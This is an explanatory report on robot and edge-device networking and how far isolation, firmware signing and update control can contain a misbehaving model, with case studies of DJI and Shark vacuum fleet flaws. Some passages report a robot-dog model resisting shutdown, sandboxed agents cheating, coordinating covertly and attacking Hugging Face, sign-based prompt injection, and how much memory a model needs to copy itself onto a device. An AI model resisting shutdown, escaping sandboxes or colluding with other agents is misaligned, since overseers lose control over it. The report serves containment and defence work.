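# Network Connections of Robots and Edge AI Devices, and Whether They Can Be Used for Containment

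## How robots and edge devices connect, and what containment would mean

An edge device is a computer outside the data centre that does some of its own processing. Cameras, robot vacuums, vehicles and humanoid robots are all edge devices, and United States rules now have a separate term, "advanced robotic device", for some of those that move. Some edge devices run an embedded model, an AI model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are stored on the device. Others send their sensor data to a model in a data centre and carry out the instructions it returns.

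Almost all robots and edge AI devices keep links to a phone, to their maker's servers and sometimes to each other. Owners and manufacturers already restrict those links to keep intruders out. Containment, which is harder, means keeping a device's reach within set limits even if a model or program on it behaves badly. A device's reach is everything that the model or program can observe, command, physically move or copy itself to.

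Robots are more ordinary as networked machines than they look. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies on humanoid security, points out that humanoids depend on Linux, standard robot middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's parts) and over-the-air updates. A cheap robot vacuum depends on much the same things, so a command sent to one passes through most of the links that matter for containment.

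### One command out, one reading back

A new robot vacuum cannot join the home network until it has the password. The owner opens the maker's app, and the phone connects to the vacuum over Bluetooth or a temporary Wi-Fi hotspot that the vacuum creates. The app uses this connection to send the network's name and password and to link the vacuum to the owner's account. The vacuum's short-range radio may stay on after setup.

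The vacuum then joins the Wi-Fi, opens a connection to the maker's servers and keeps it open. Home routers usually block connections that start on the internet but allow those that start inside the house, and once a connection is open, messages can flow both ways. The maker's server can therefore send the vacuum commands even if the router blocks incoming connections.

When the owner taps "clean the kitchen", the app can send the command straight through the router if the phone is on the same network and the product allows it. Otherwise, as *Beware of the App!* (2019) describes for smart devices in general, the command goes to the maker's cloud server, which relays it to the machine, even if the phone is only a metre away. Some products have no local route. For example, apps built on Tuya Smart, a framework for connected devices, could reach the device only through the cloud.

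Many makers use a message broker, a server that relays messages between devices, apps and the maker's own systems. A common protocol for this is MQTT. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (González-Escarpeta, García Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Every message carries a topic, a label such as "vacuum 4711, commands". The app publishes a command under that topic, and the broker forwards it to the vacuum, which has subscribed to the topic. The app and the vacuum don't need a direct connection to each other. MQTT also offers delivery at most once, at least once or exactly once. The choice matters for a robot because "return to the dock" does no harm if it arrives twice, while "move forward half a metre" might. A broker can also hold messages for a device that has dropped off the network, so disconnecting a robot may delay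 a command without cancelling it.

Status data returns by the same route. The vacuum publishes its battery level under a status topic, and the broker passes it to every subscriber with permission to read it. These subscribers include the owner's app and usually the maker's own systems. The status and sensor data sent to the maker are called telemetry. The owner sees a battery icon in the app but can't see the copy that goes to the maker.

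The vacuum also contacts an update server from time to time, downloads any newer firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the device), installs it and restarts. A device's update channel consists of the servers, keys and people through which it receives new software. Some products, especially vehicles, also have a cellular modem with its own SIM card. The modem's traffic doesn't pass through the owner's router, so switching off the Wi-Fi doesn't disconnect it.

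Without such a modem, all of the vacuum's internet traffic passes through one point in the home. For *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024), researchers in Oslo reset an iRobot Roomba i7 to factory settings, let it use iRobot's cloud and app, and routed its Wi-Fi traffic through an extra access point, so that all of it appeared under one address and they could record it. They only recorded the traffic, but an owner could filter or block it at the same point.

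Some designs don't need the maker's cloud. Home Assistant, automation software that runs on a computer in the house, can reach small sensors and switches through an MQTT broker on the local network or, where the devices run firmware called ESPHome, over a direct connection. Both arrangements can encrypt their traffic. MQTT has no encryption of its own and commonly relies on TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, to protect traffic between each client and the broker. Encryption keeps a stranger on the network from reading or altering a command, but it doesn't limit what the machines at either end do, and containment has to assume that one of them is already misbehaving. González-Escarpeta and colleagues exclude a compromised Home Assistant server and supply-chain attacks from their analysis.

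### Who is connecting, and what they may do

Authentication is how a robot proves its identity to a server. It uses a device credential, which may be a token, a key or a certificate. With a certificate, the robot holds a private key that it never sends. The certificate contains the matching public key and is signed by an authority the server trusts. When the robot connects, it signs data from that session with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key to confirm that whoever is connecting holds the private key.

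AWS's *Authorization*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, defines authorisation as granting permissions to an authenticated identity. In its example, a device with the same certificate could be allowed to access every MQTT topic or only one. Brokers typically keep these permissions in access control lists. *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026) explains that the lists set which topics each client may use and whether it may publish or subscribe.

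A sensible permission list for a vacuum lets it only publish to its own status topic and subscribe to its own command topic. Where the list is missing or grants everything, a valid credential for one machine gives access to all the others on the broker. One owner found roughly 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums within reach this way (Fortune, 2026). Authentication can also fail. If machines share a credential, the broker cannot tell them apart, so it cannot apply a separate rule to any one of them. AWS's *Identity and access management* advises one certificate per device and treats two devices with the same credential as a sign of faulty setup or cloning. A robot lawnmower examined by the security firm IOActive (2026) had the same credentials as every other unit in its fleet, meaning all the devices of one maker or model that connect to the same servers.

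AWS also recommends keeping the private key in a secure element, a protected piece of hardware that never releases the key. This helps only partly with containment. A misbehaving program cannot copy the key to another computer, but while it runs on the robot it may still be able to have the hardware sign for it, and so connect as the robot. The robot's permissions are then the only remaining limit. An operator can tighten them remotely, but a device may keep access for several minutes after the operator revokes it, because the service uses stored copies of its rules.

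### Four kinds of reach

Nearly every device can observe, which includes access to cameras, microphones, maps of the home and any messages the device is allowed to read. This information can also leave the home. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of research on robots that learn from their own experience, notes that when the model runs in the cloud, each decision it makes for a robot requires pictures of the home, including the people there and any documents in view, to be sent to it.

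A device can command others through the broker, where permissions are loose, or through the home network. González-Escarpeta and colleagues warn against trusting the home network merely because it is inside the house. A machine on the same segment can redirect its neighbours' traffic through itself. If that traffic has no encryption or authentication, the machine can also change what they receive, so a compromised camera could alter the messages sent to a door lock.

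Products differ most in what they can do physically. A smart speaker can make noise, a robot vacuum can push things over, and a car can kill someone. A list of network permissions doesn't show these differences.

Hosting a copy of a model is the most demanding kind, and many devices have too little memory for it. A model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each takes up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes, so seven billion parameters at four bits take up 3.5 gigabytes, not counting working space. The ESP32, a microcontroller common in home automation, has about half a megabyte of working memory, roughly 1/7,000 of that. The Jetson Orin computers that Surve and colleagues list among humanoids' AI hardware have 4 to 64 gigabytes, and most of them could hold such a model. Worms that use an AI model to spread have already prompted press warnings about larger machines, including Tom's Guide's *How AI worms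 could threaten cars and drones*.

A model running elsewhere can command a device with too little memory to host it, so limited memory offers less protection than memory estimates alone would indicate. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) studies this arrangement, in which a general coding agent with web access, a command line and a file system controls a robot through ordinary software tools. The agent can produce a harmful outcome through a series of calls that are each harmless on their own, and a filter that judges one command at a time would probably miss it. Cutting the robot's network connection stops a remote model from controlling it, but not a model embedded in the robot.

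### An intruder, or the device's own model

Discussions of dangerous robots often conflate two situations that need different defences. In a takeover, an outsider gains control of a device whose software may have worked as its maker intended until then. In the other situation, the device's own model causes the unwanted action without outside interference, either through error or because training gave it aims that its maker did not intend.

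Network isolation, one of three controls that come up for both robots and edge AI devices, blocks or restricts a device's connections to other devices and to the internet. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC CTU, a robotics institute in Prague, recommends a separate network zone with no direct internet access, a rule that blocks all traffic not on an approved list, and a local computer to run the AI models. Going fully offline gives more assurance that no data leaves, but it removes remote management, over-the-air updates and some of the AI functions.

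Firmware signing attaches a cryptographic signature to firmware so a device can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. Verified boot repeats the check every time the device starts. Code in memory that can't be changed checks the next stage before running it, and that stage checks the one after. If even one bit has been altered, the device refuses to run the code. Update control means deciding who may send software through the update channel.

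Network isolation stops an outsider from taking over a robot through the internet, but not through other routes, the most obvious being short-range radio. The advice to Unitree owners in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* was to use only isolated Wi-Fi and to switch off Bluetooth as well. Firmware signing stops an outsider from replacing the robot's software if the signing key is still secret and the checking code is sound, but it doesn't stop someone from sending ordinary commands with a stolen credential. Update control stops an outsider from pushing malicious software to a whole fleet, as long as whoever holds the keys can be trusted. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels, most of which are outside the robot's body.

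When the threat comes from the device's own model, network isolation can confine the model to the device's sensors and motors. This helps only if harm within the robot's physical range is tolerable and the remaining connections are used only for their stated purpose. Firmware signing helps least, because a signature identifies the issuer but doesn't show whether the model will behave safely. Signing can still keep a model from installing altered software on its own device or another, as long as those devices check everything they run, including model weights. Update control can withhold a faulty version and deliver a corrected one, but only if someone has noticed the fault and the device can receive the correction.

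Isolating robots can therefore prevent their repair, as a 2026 recall by the robotaxi company Waymo illustrates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a defect that may cause a car to enter a freeway construction zone and drive on at speed, because its software gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards or fails to recognise the zone. The recall covered up to 3,871 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the remedy, new software that a fleet cut off from its update channel could not receive.

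One kind of attack belongs to both situations, because an outsider starts it without breaking into anything and the robot's own signed, unmodified model carries it out. A model that reads camera images may treat a sign or an arranged object as an instruction, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that misleading signs weakened every guard in one set of tests. None of the three controls would stop this, because the instruction arrives through the camera rather than over a network link. Safeguards on the robot's behaviour might stop it. The same review reports that with one such safeguard, LEASH, four of six models caused no observed harm on a physical robot, though the other two did cause harm. Robots still completed 84.6% of tasks safely.

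### What has been reported

Takeovers have been publicly documented for years, though much of the record consists of researchers showing that they could get in. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported in October that Sammy Azdoufal, a researcher, had gained access to apparently every robot of this model in use, along with 13 million of their conversations. Criminals have mostly wanted large numbers of household devices to build botnets (networks of hijacked machines). Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on humanoids as of 2025.

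Errors by a machine's own software are also well documented. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures, of which 44 concern physical autonomous systems that do not use generative AI. In 43 of the 44, someone suffered real harm. The registry's other counts indicate that none of the 44 involved an attacker. It lists 82 failures in which the machine itself acted and there was no adversary. Generative systems account for 38 of these, and the remaining 44 match the physical systems both in number and in how many did harm. Waymo's construction-zone defect is a failure of this type.

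No incident appears to be on record in which a model inside a device used the device's connections to extend its own reach. Kumar and colleagues describe none. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, sorted 199 incidents with AI agents into ten settings, from coding to payments, and none of the ten is for robots or edge devices. This is weak evidence that no such incident has happened, because both catalogues depend on what people choose to disclose. Kumar and colleagues also caution that their counts reflect who publishes and cannot give failure rates.

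Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a laboratory demonstration in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less frequent but did not eliminate it.

The closest real incident involved servers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through hacking tests in sandboxes, closed computing environments that it had intended to keep isolated. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the investigations that followed. According to Wang and colleagues, agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal package repository, a store of software that the sandboxes could reach, and noticed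 other agents there. Without direction from any outsider, one agent opened a message board, about 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step offline with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In runs that gave agents a written rule against messaging each other and also told them about scoring, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The researchers advise keeping shared services out of the sandbox. A home robot's shared services are its message broker and its update server, and an owner who closes them usually loses the app and the repairs too.

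## Robot models that run without a network

Cutting a robot's connections reduces its capabilities least when its model is stored on the robot. Google DeepMind released such a model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, in June 2025 and a second version in July 2026. Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, a written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and output numbers that control its movements.

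### Google DeepMind's offline model

Three months before the first On-Device release, Google's robots still depended on a data centre. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the cloud version, describes a large component on Google's servers that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small one on the robot that turns the result into movements. On-Device runs entirely on the robot. It builds on Gemma, Google's family of small models, though neither of its model cards gives a parameter count.

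*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) reports that robots unzipped bags and folded clothes with the whole model running locally. Google had trained the model only for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. Engineers then adapted it to a two-armed Franka robot, which folded a dress and assembled an industrial belt, and to Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik. The model learned new tasks from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations.

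In Google's own tests, the offline model came close to the cloud version. On nine tasks with unfamiliar scenes, instructions or movements, the cloud version succeeded roughly 60% to 75% of the time and the offline one roughly 52% to 74%. The best earlier model that could run on a robot succeeded 11% to 36% of the time. The gap between the cloud and offline versions was wider when they learned seven new tasks from fewer than 100 examples each, with the cloud version succeeding 80% of the time and the offline one about 68%. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) says the two perform "similarly" in generalising and following instructions, which is fair for most of these results.

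The second version learns to control new robots much better than the first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) plots success rate against the hours of training data for each task. On the SO101, a cheap robot arm, the new model rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the data increased, while the old one never got past 6.7%. The new model did best on a two-armed robot from Dexmate, where it reached 75.6% and the old one 33.3%, but it still failed about one attempt in four.

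According to the same card, the model is weak on tasks unlike those in training and on robots with many joints. Google evaluated it mainly on standing, two-armed robots, and puts walking and whole-body control outside its scope. The larger Gemini Robotics 2, released on the same day, can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also describes a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which directs tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. Google calls the offline model competitive with larger ones on familiar tasks but gives no figures for version 2. In late November 2026, that model was still available only to Google DeepMind's trusted testers.

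### Safety checks that need the internet

On-Device can only output movements, which limits its reach whether or not the robot is online. It can't write a message, a program or a network request, so it can make little direct use of a connection. However, a robot hand can press a button, and other software on the robot may have wider abilities.

The safety arrangements are less suited to running without a network. Parada describes two layers for the first version. Google's Live API, an online service, handles what the company calls semantic and content safety, roughly whether the instruction and its meaning are acceptable. Low-level controllers on the robot then carry out the movements within physical limits. For the second version, Google DeepMind recommends a reasoning model to judge the task, hardware-specific safety mechanisms, and controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force.

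Google's newest reasoning model for this job is ER 2, which it offers through its online platforms. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. A robot without a connection can't use a model on Google's servers. It keeps its collision avoidance and force limits but loses the layer that might detect that a collision-free movement is about to put bleach in the wrong bottle. A developer could fit a smaller reasoning model on the robot, but it would take up memory and probably have worse judgement. Anyone who isolates such a robot for safety has to check which of its safeguards were online.

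### Fast controllers and slow planners

Google's split between a large remote component and a small local one is common because a robot's tasks have very different deadlines. A robot must correct its grip or balance within milliseconds, but it can take a second or more to decide which cupboard the plates belong in. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot AI, says the fast control loop makes tens of corrections a second, which leaves tens of milliseconds for each. A round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds, and some trips take much longer or fail. The survey therefore favours keeping fast control on the robot and allows slower planning to run elsewhere.

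A cloud model can still help control a robot's movements by sending several actions at once, a technique called action chunking. The 2025 cloud version of *Gemini Robotics* took about 250 milliseconds to turn an observation into actions, yet the robot made 50 movements a second. The robot makes 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 movements during that delay, so each reply must contain at least 13 to keep the robot from pausing. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) describes action chunking with five actions per reply.

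Some newer designs never wait for the cloud. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the remote planner works from a slightly old camera image, and a controller on the robot combines the planner's latest output with the current image. This helps the robot tolerate a bad connection, but cutting the connection may not stop it promptly, because the controller still has the last plan it received. To prevent this, the maker has to add a time limit after which an old plan expires. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends timeouts among other checks in a robot's software, along with an emergency stop that works independently.

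A robot may lose some ability when it can't reach a model running elsewhere. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) presents Microsoft Research findings that running the model off the robot can improve task success as well as efficiency. Tests of the original Gemini Robotics also suggest this. Google compared it with two models that it had trained on the same data and ran on a workstation with a gaming graphics card. The cloud-backed model exceeded 80% success on half of 20 tasks and was the only one to succeed at all on some of the harder ones. The report attributes much of this to its more powerful backbone. However, On-Device removed most of that advantage within three months, so measurements of what a robot loses offline can quickly become outdated.

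The planner can run on a local computer instead of in a distant data centre. AppleInsider's *How a Mac mini powers a staggeringly capable robot without human training* (2026) describes Apple researchers using a small desktop computer to guide a Unitree humanoid through unfamiliar rooms. An owner with a similar setup could block internet access without disabling the planner. The robot's reach would then depend partly on what else the desktop computer can access.

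### When Moxie's servers closed

Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children, made by the Californian company Embodied. It had a face, a camera, microphones and motors, but its conversation came from a large language model in the cloud. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed, and that Moxie would stop working. The hardware was sound, but the robot couldn't perform its core functions without the company's servers.

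Embodied then offered a partial fix called OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on a computer at home. The robots needed a final software update to connect to it, and only Embodied could send that update, so owners had to install it while the company's servers were still running. The standard version of OpenMoxie also required an OpenAI account for conversation, so owners who ran their own server still depended on another company's model.

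Moxie is about as favourable a case for containment as exists. The capable model was never inside the robot, so the robot could do very little once the connection was lost. The drawback is that one company's bankruptcy can disable every unit it has sold. Robots can already avoid this weakness for simple conversation. *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* (Papp, 2026) covers a guide to running all of the conversational AI locally for a small desktop robot from Hugging Face. Such a robot would keep working if its maker went out of business, but this also means its maker could not disable its conversation by closing a server.

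### What Figure, 1X and Matic keep on board

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. *Helix* describes a planner with 7 billion parameters that updates its interpretation of the scene seven to nine times a second, and a controller with 80 million parameters that adjusts the upper body 200 times a second. Each runs on its own graphics processor inside the robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a network of 10 million parameters that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A robot using this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help.

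These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* that onboard computers host only "reflex-scale competence". As an example, the survey compares OpenVLA, a model of about 7 billion parameters, with a 7.4-million-parameter controller that can run on a robot in real time. Figure's robots already run a planner of OpenVLA's size on board. Running on board does not make a model reliable, however. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's newer Helix 2.5 completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

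Figure's robots don't need a connection to move, but the company wants one to improve them. Its Figure 03 has a 10-gigabit wireless link, which Figure says lets the whole fleet upload terabytes of data for learning. At full speed, uploading one terabyte would take about 13 minutes. Human operators also produced about 500 hours of training data for the original Helix by controlling robots remotely. Figure describes its later demonstrations as fully autonomous.

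1X's humanoid NEO, which went on sale to early buyers for $20,000, has an onboard model called Redwood for moving, perceiving and learning, but still relies on remote operators for some chores. When NEO can't yet do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operates the robot. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says that the owner can put rooms off limits and may be able to have people blurred in the picture. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators take over only on request.

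According to AiNews, 1X also lets owners opt out of sharing data and keep the robot's local autonomy. The company's chief executive has acknowledged that NEO works better the more data its owner shares. An owner who cuts the connection entirely loses the human operators, so the robot can no longer do any chores that need them. Cutting the connection may be harder than it sounds, because Humanoid.guide's *1X NEO humanoid guide* lists 5G, which bypasses the home router, as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

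Matic, another Californian company, sells a robot vacuum designed to work without the cloud. The vacuum maps the home and recognises objects with its own cameras and processor, and Matic says that the images stay in the home. Vacuuming is a narrow enough job that nobody needs to take over remotely. The vacuum receives software updates over the internet, so an owner who disconnects it permanently loses those updates.

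Companies that build larger robot models disagree on where to run them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, contrasts Figure with Physical Intelligence, whose π0.7 model runs outside the robot on a single H100, a data-centre processor. The firm expects Google DeepMind and Nvidia to favour large cloud models with a small local one for control and safety. A household may soon own several robots that look equally independent but respond quite differently to a blocked connection.

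### What fits in a robot's memory

The 3.5 GB needed for 7 billion parameters assumes 4 bits per parameter. Developers often train and publish models at 16 bits, which takes four times the memory, then compress them to 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. The last two columns below apply to the 4-bit size.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Unitree G1 main board, 8 GB | Jetson Thor, 128 GB |
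|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Fits, with little to spare | Fits |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Does not fit | Fits |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The G1 is a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a study mainly of the robot's security flaws, found 8 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage on its main board, so a 70-billion-parameter model would not even fit on the drive. Unitree also sells research versions with an extra Nvidia computer. NEO's computer is based on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's high-end computer for robots. NEO's quoted speed of up to 2,070 trillion operations a second matches the version of Jetson Thor with 128 GB of memory.

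Besides its weights, a language model has to keep data in memory for every token, or piece of a word, that it has processed or generated. In Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, this data takes up about half a megabyte per token, so 4,000 tokens need 2 GB on top of the 3.5 GB of weights. On a G1, that would leave 2.5 GB for the operating system and all the software that keeps the robot upright. Newer models store this data more compactly.

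Speed is often the tighter limit. An ordinary model reads all its weights from memory to produce each token, and Thor can read about 273 GB a second. That allows at most 78 tokens a second from a 3.5 GB model and fewer than eight from a 35 GB one. The slower rate might be enough for planning but not for catching a falling glass. Some models run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, though all the parameters still have to be stored. Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters and generates predictions as video, would take up only 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but SemiAnalysis reports that it needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors to run in real time.

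In late 2026, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold a conversation, describe a camera image, follow instructions and write short programs, but it is much less dependable than a larger model on jobs with many steps. Models of around 70 billion parameters can use software tools, find faults in programs and keep to a plan for longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, with 32 GB of memory, could run models that matched the best available six to twelve months earlier. If that lag has held, NEO's computer has room for a model about as capable as the best of late 2025 or early 2026. Benchmark scores probably overstate the ability of smaller models somewhat, but such a model would still be far more capable than folding towels requires.

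The sizes of the strongest commercial models are secret, including those of the OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face. The downloadable models closest to them in ability tend to have from several hundred billion to more than a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters would nearly fill the memory of four Thor computers. A model of that size could not copy itself whole onto a G1 or a NEO, even if it did well in tests of self-copying. A G1 has too little memory to host anything much larger than 7 billion parameters, but a robot like NEO now has enough to host larger models.

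## Robot vacuums: one device's credential and the whole fleet

A robot vacuum has much less computing power than a humanoid like NEO, but it can provide access to far more machines. In 2026, researchers found that servers run by DJI and SharkNinja let anyone with the credential from a single vacuum access thousands of other people's machines. Neither researcher had to break into the servers, which accepted a genuine credential but didn't restrict it to the vacuum it came from.

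### An owner with a game controller

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and a microphone. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and built a remote-control app. The app had to prove that he owned a Romo, so he extracted his vacuum's private token, a device credential. The token should have given access only to that vacuum's data, but about 7,000 Romos responded when the app connected.

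The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration on 10 February 2026. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The robots sent messages every three seconds, giving their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning, how far they had travelled and what obstacles they had met. The total was more than 10,000 devices when it included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

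The reporter wondered at first whether the AI assistant had made up the robots. To check, he asked a colleague for the 14-digit serial number of a Romo the colleague had just reviewed. With only that number, Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes, he also had a floor plan of the colleague's home, in another country, with the correct shape and size of each room.

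There is less evidence about cameras and steering. Azdoufal told The Verge that he could drive other Romos and look and listen through them, and that he had tried this with a friend. The reporter saw Azdoufal open the live video from his own vacuum without its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, the technology chief of a French IT consultancy, said that a restricted version of the app showed him his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the vacuum. By the day of the demonstration, DJI had blocked steering, video and sound for the colleague's robot. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, wrote of a researcher "remotely driving strangers' vacuums", but Azdoufal described controlling only one other person's vacuum, his friend's.

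### Two patches in three days

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI said in its first statement that it had resolved the issue the previous week. Thousands of robots, including the review unit, then appeared on Azdoufal's map.

In a second statement, DJI said that it had found the flaw in an internal review in late January and had installed a first patch on 8 February. That patch had not reached all of its "service nodes", the machines that together run the service. A second patch on 10 February covered the rest. By Wednesday morning, Azdoufal's app could no longer reach any robot, even his own. DJI made both changes on its servers, so owners did not have to do anything.

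DJI said that access to live video was theoretically possible but that actual cases were extremely rare. It said nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions", which it did not explain. Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the flaw by itself, and DJI's statement includes no evidence that would settle whether it did.

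Azdoufal said at least two weaknesses remained after the patches. One let an owner view the video from their own Romo without the PIN. He considered the other so serious that The Verge agreed not to describe it until DJI had more time. On 17 February DroneXL reported that DJI expected to deal with the remaining problem within weeks. DroneXL also predicted that politicians in Washington would use the case against DJI. Azdoufal later received a $30,000 bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

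### Why encryption did not help

DJI stressed that the Romo had always encrypted its traffic with TLS, while Azdoufal said that he could read everything in plain text. Both statements can be true because the message broker decrypts what a vacuum sends and encrypts it again for each subscriber, who can then read it.

DroneXL reports that DJI's broker did not limit which topics each client could subscribe to, so any client with a valid credential could use a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topic names, to request every vacuum's messages at once.

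When a fleet does not limit each credential to its own device, the number of ways in grows with the square of the fleet's size. If each of 7,000 credentials gives access only to its own vacuum, there are 7,000 permitted combinations of credential and vacuum. If each gives access to every vacuum, there are 7,000 × 7,000, or 49 million. Each Romo that DJI sold added another home that an intruder could look into and another credential that could give access to the other vacuums.

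Two other protections were also weaker than they sounded. DJI said that it stored data from Romos, including those in Europe, on servers in the United States. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that a server's location doesn't stop DJI's employees in China from reading the data on it. Azdoufal had read the data from Spain. When the Romo launched in Europe, DroneXL praised it for storing room maps on the vacuum instead of in the cloud, but the colleague's vacuum still sent its floor plan when Azdoufal's app requested it.

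End-to-end encryption would have helped more, because only the vacuum and the owner's phone would hold the keys, so neither another client nor the maker could read the video or the map. A stranger could still send commands unless the vacuum also checked that they came from the owner's phone.

### Shark's certificates

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as tokay0 described a similar flaw in robot vacuums from SharkNinja, the American company behind the Shark brand. Each vacuum connects to Amazon's cloud with a certificate that should give it access only to its own messages. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that someone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could also send commands to others.

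AWS calls this inbox a device shadow, a record in the cloud that holds a device's settings and the commands waiting for it. SharkNinja's permissions let the holder of one certificate write to other vacuums' shadows as well as read their messages. The vacuums also accepted system commands through their shadows and ran them with full privileges. A stranger could therefore have run their own software on a Shark, whereas on a Romo they could at most have used functions that DJI had built, such as the camera and the motors.

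tokay0 bought two vacuums of different models to test this. He took the first one apart and extracted its certificate, which required physical access. With that certificate he took control of the second vacuum through the cloud, watched its live camera feed and drove it around. The vacuums he tested also kept the home's map and stored its Wi-Fi password without encryption.

Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security firm Finite State, who called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The certificate correctly proved which vacuum it belonged to, but the cloud did not restrict its access to that vacuum. Shuttleworth also blamed unsafe handling of commands and weak protection of the vacuum's start-up and debugging functions, which exposed the certificate. Each weakness might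 have looked minor if tested separately, but together they could have let someone who dismantled one vacuum gain access to a large part of the fleet.

Shark's fleet did have one internal boundary, because a certificate worked only in its own geographical region of the AWS cloud. DJI also had separate servers for the United States, Europe and China, but Azdoufal showed The Verge that he could get into all of them. A regional boundary is crude containment when a region holds more than a million devices, but it does limit the damage from one stolen certificate.

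CyberInsider (2026) reports that another Shark vacuum with older firmware had narrower cloud permissions. This suggests that SharkNinja introduced the mistake later, when it changed how it set up new devices. A maker therefore can't assume that a safeguard on one model will carry over to the next.

### What 674,000 replies mean

tokay0 watched the traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours and recorded 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816, or 44%, sent a reply linked to the command feature. Tom's Hardware describes the replies as answers to a probe, while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) describes tokay0 as observing devices without testing them individually. Both accounts agree that he did not compromise them.

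A reply indicates that a device has the command feature, but it doesn't prove that an intruder's command would have worked on that device or show that anyone had sent one. The figure of 674,000 is best read as a rough count of the devices in one region that an intruder might have been able to control.

The true number could be higher, since the count leaves out other regions and any vacuum that was offline that day. tokay0 wrote that it was difficult to estimate how many devices the flaw affected, and harder still to find out which ones had certificates with excessive permissions. The number of such certificates matters less, because one was enough to endanger all the vulnerable devices in its region. The permissions belong to the sender's certificate, so a vacuum with a properly restricted certificate could still receive commands sent with an overly permissive one.

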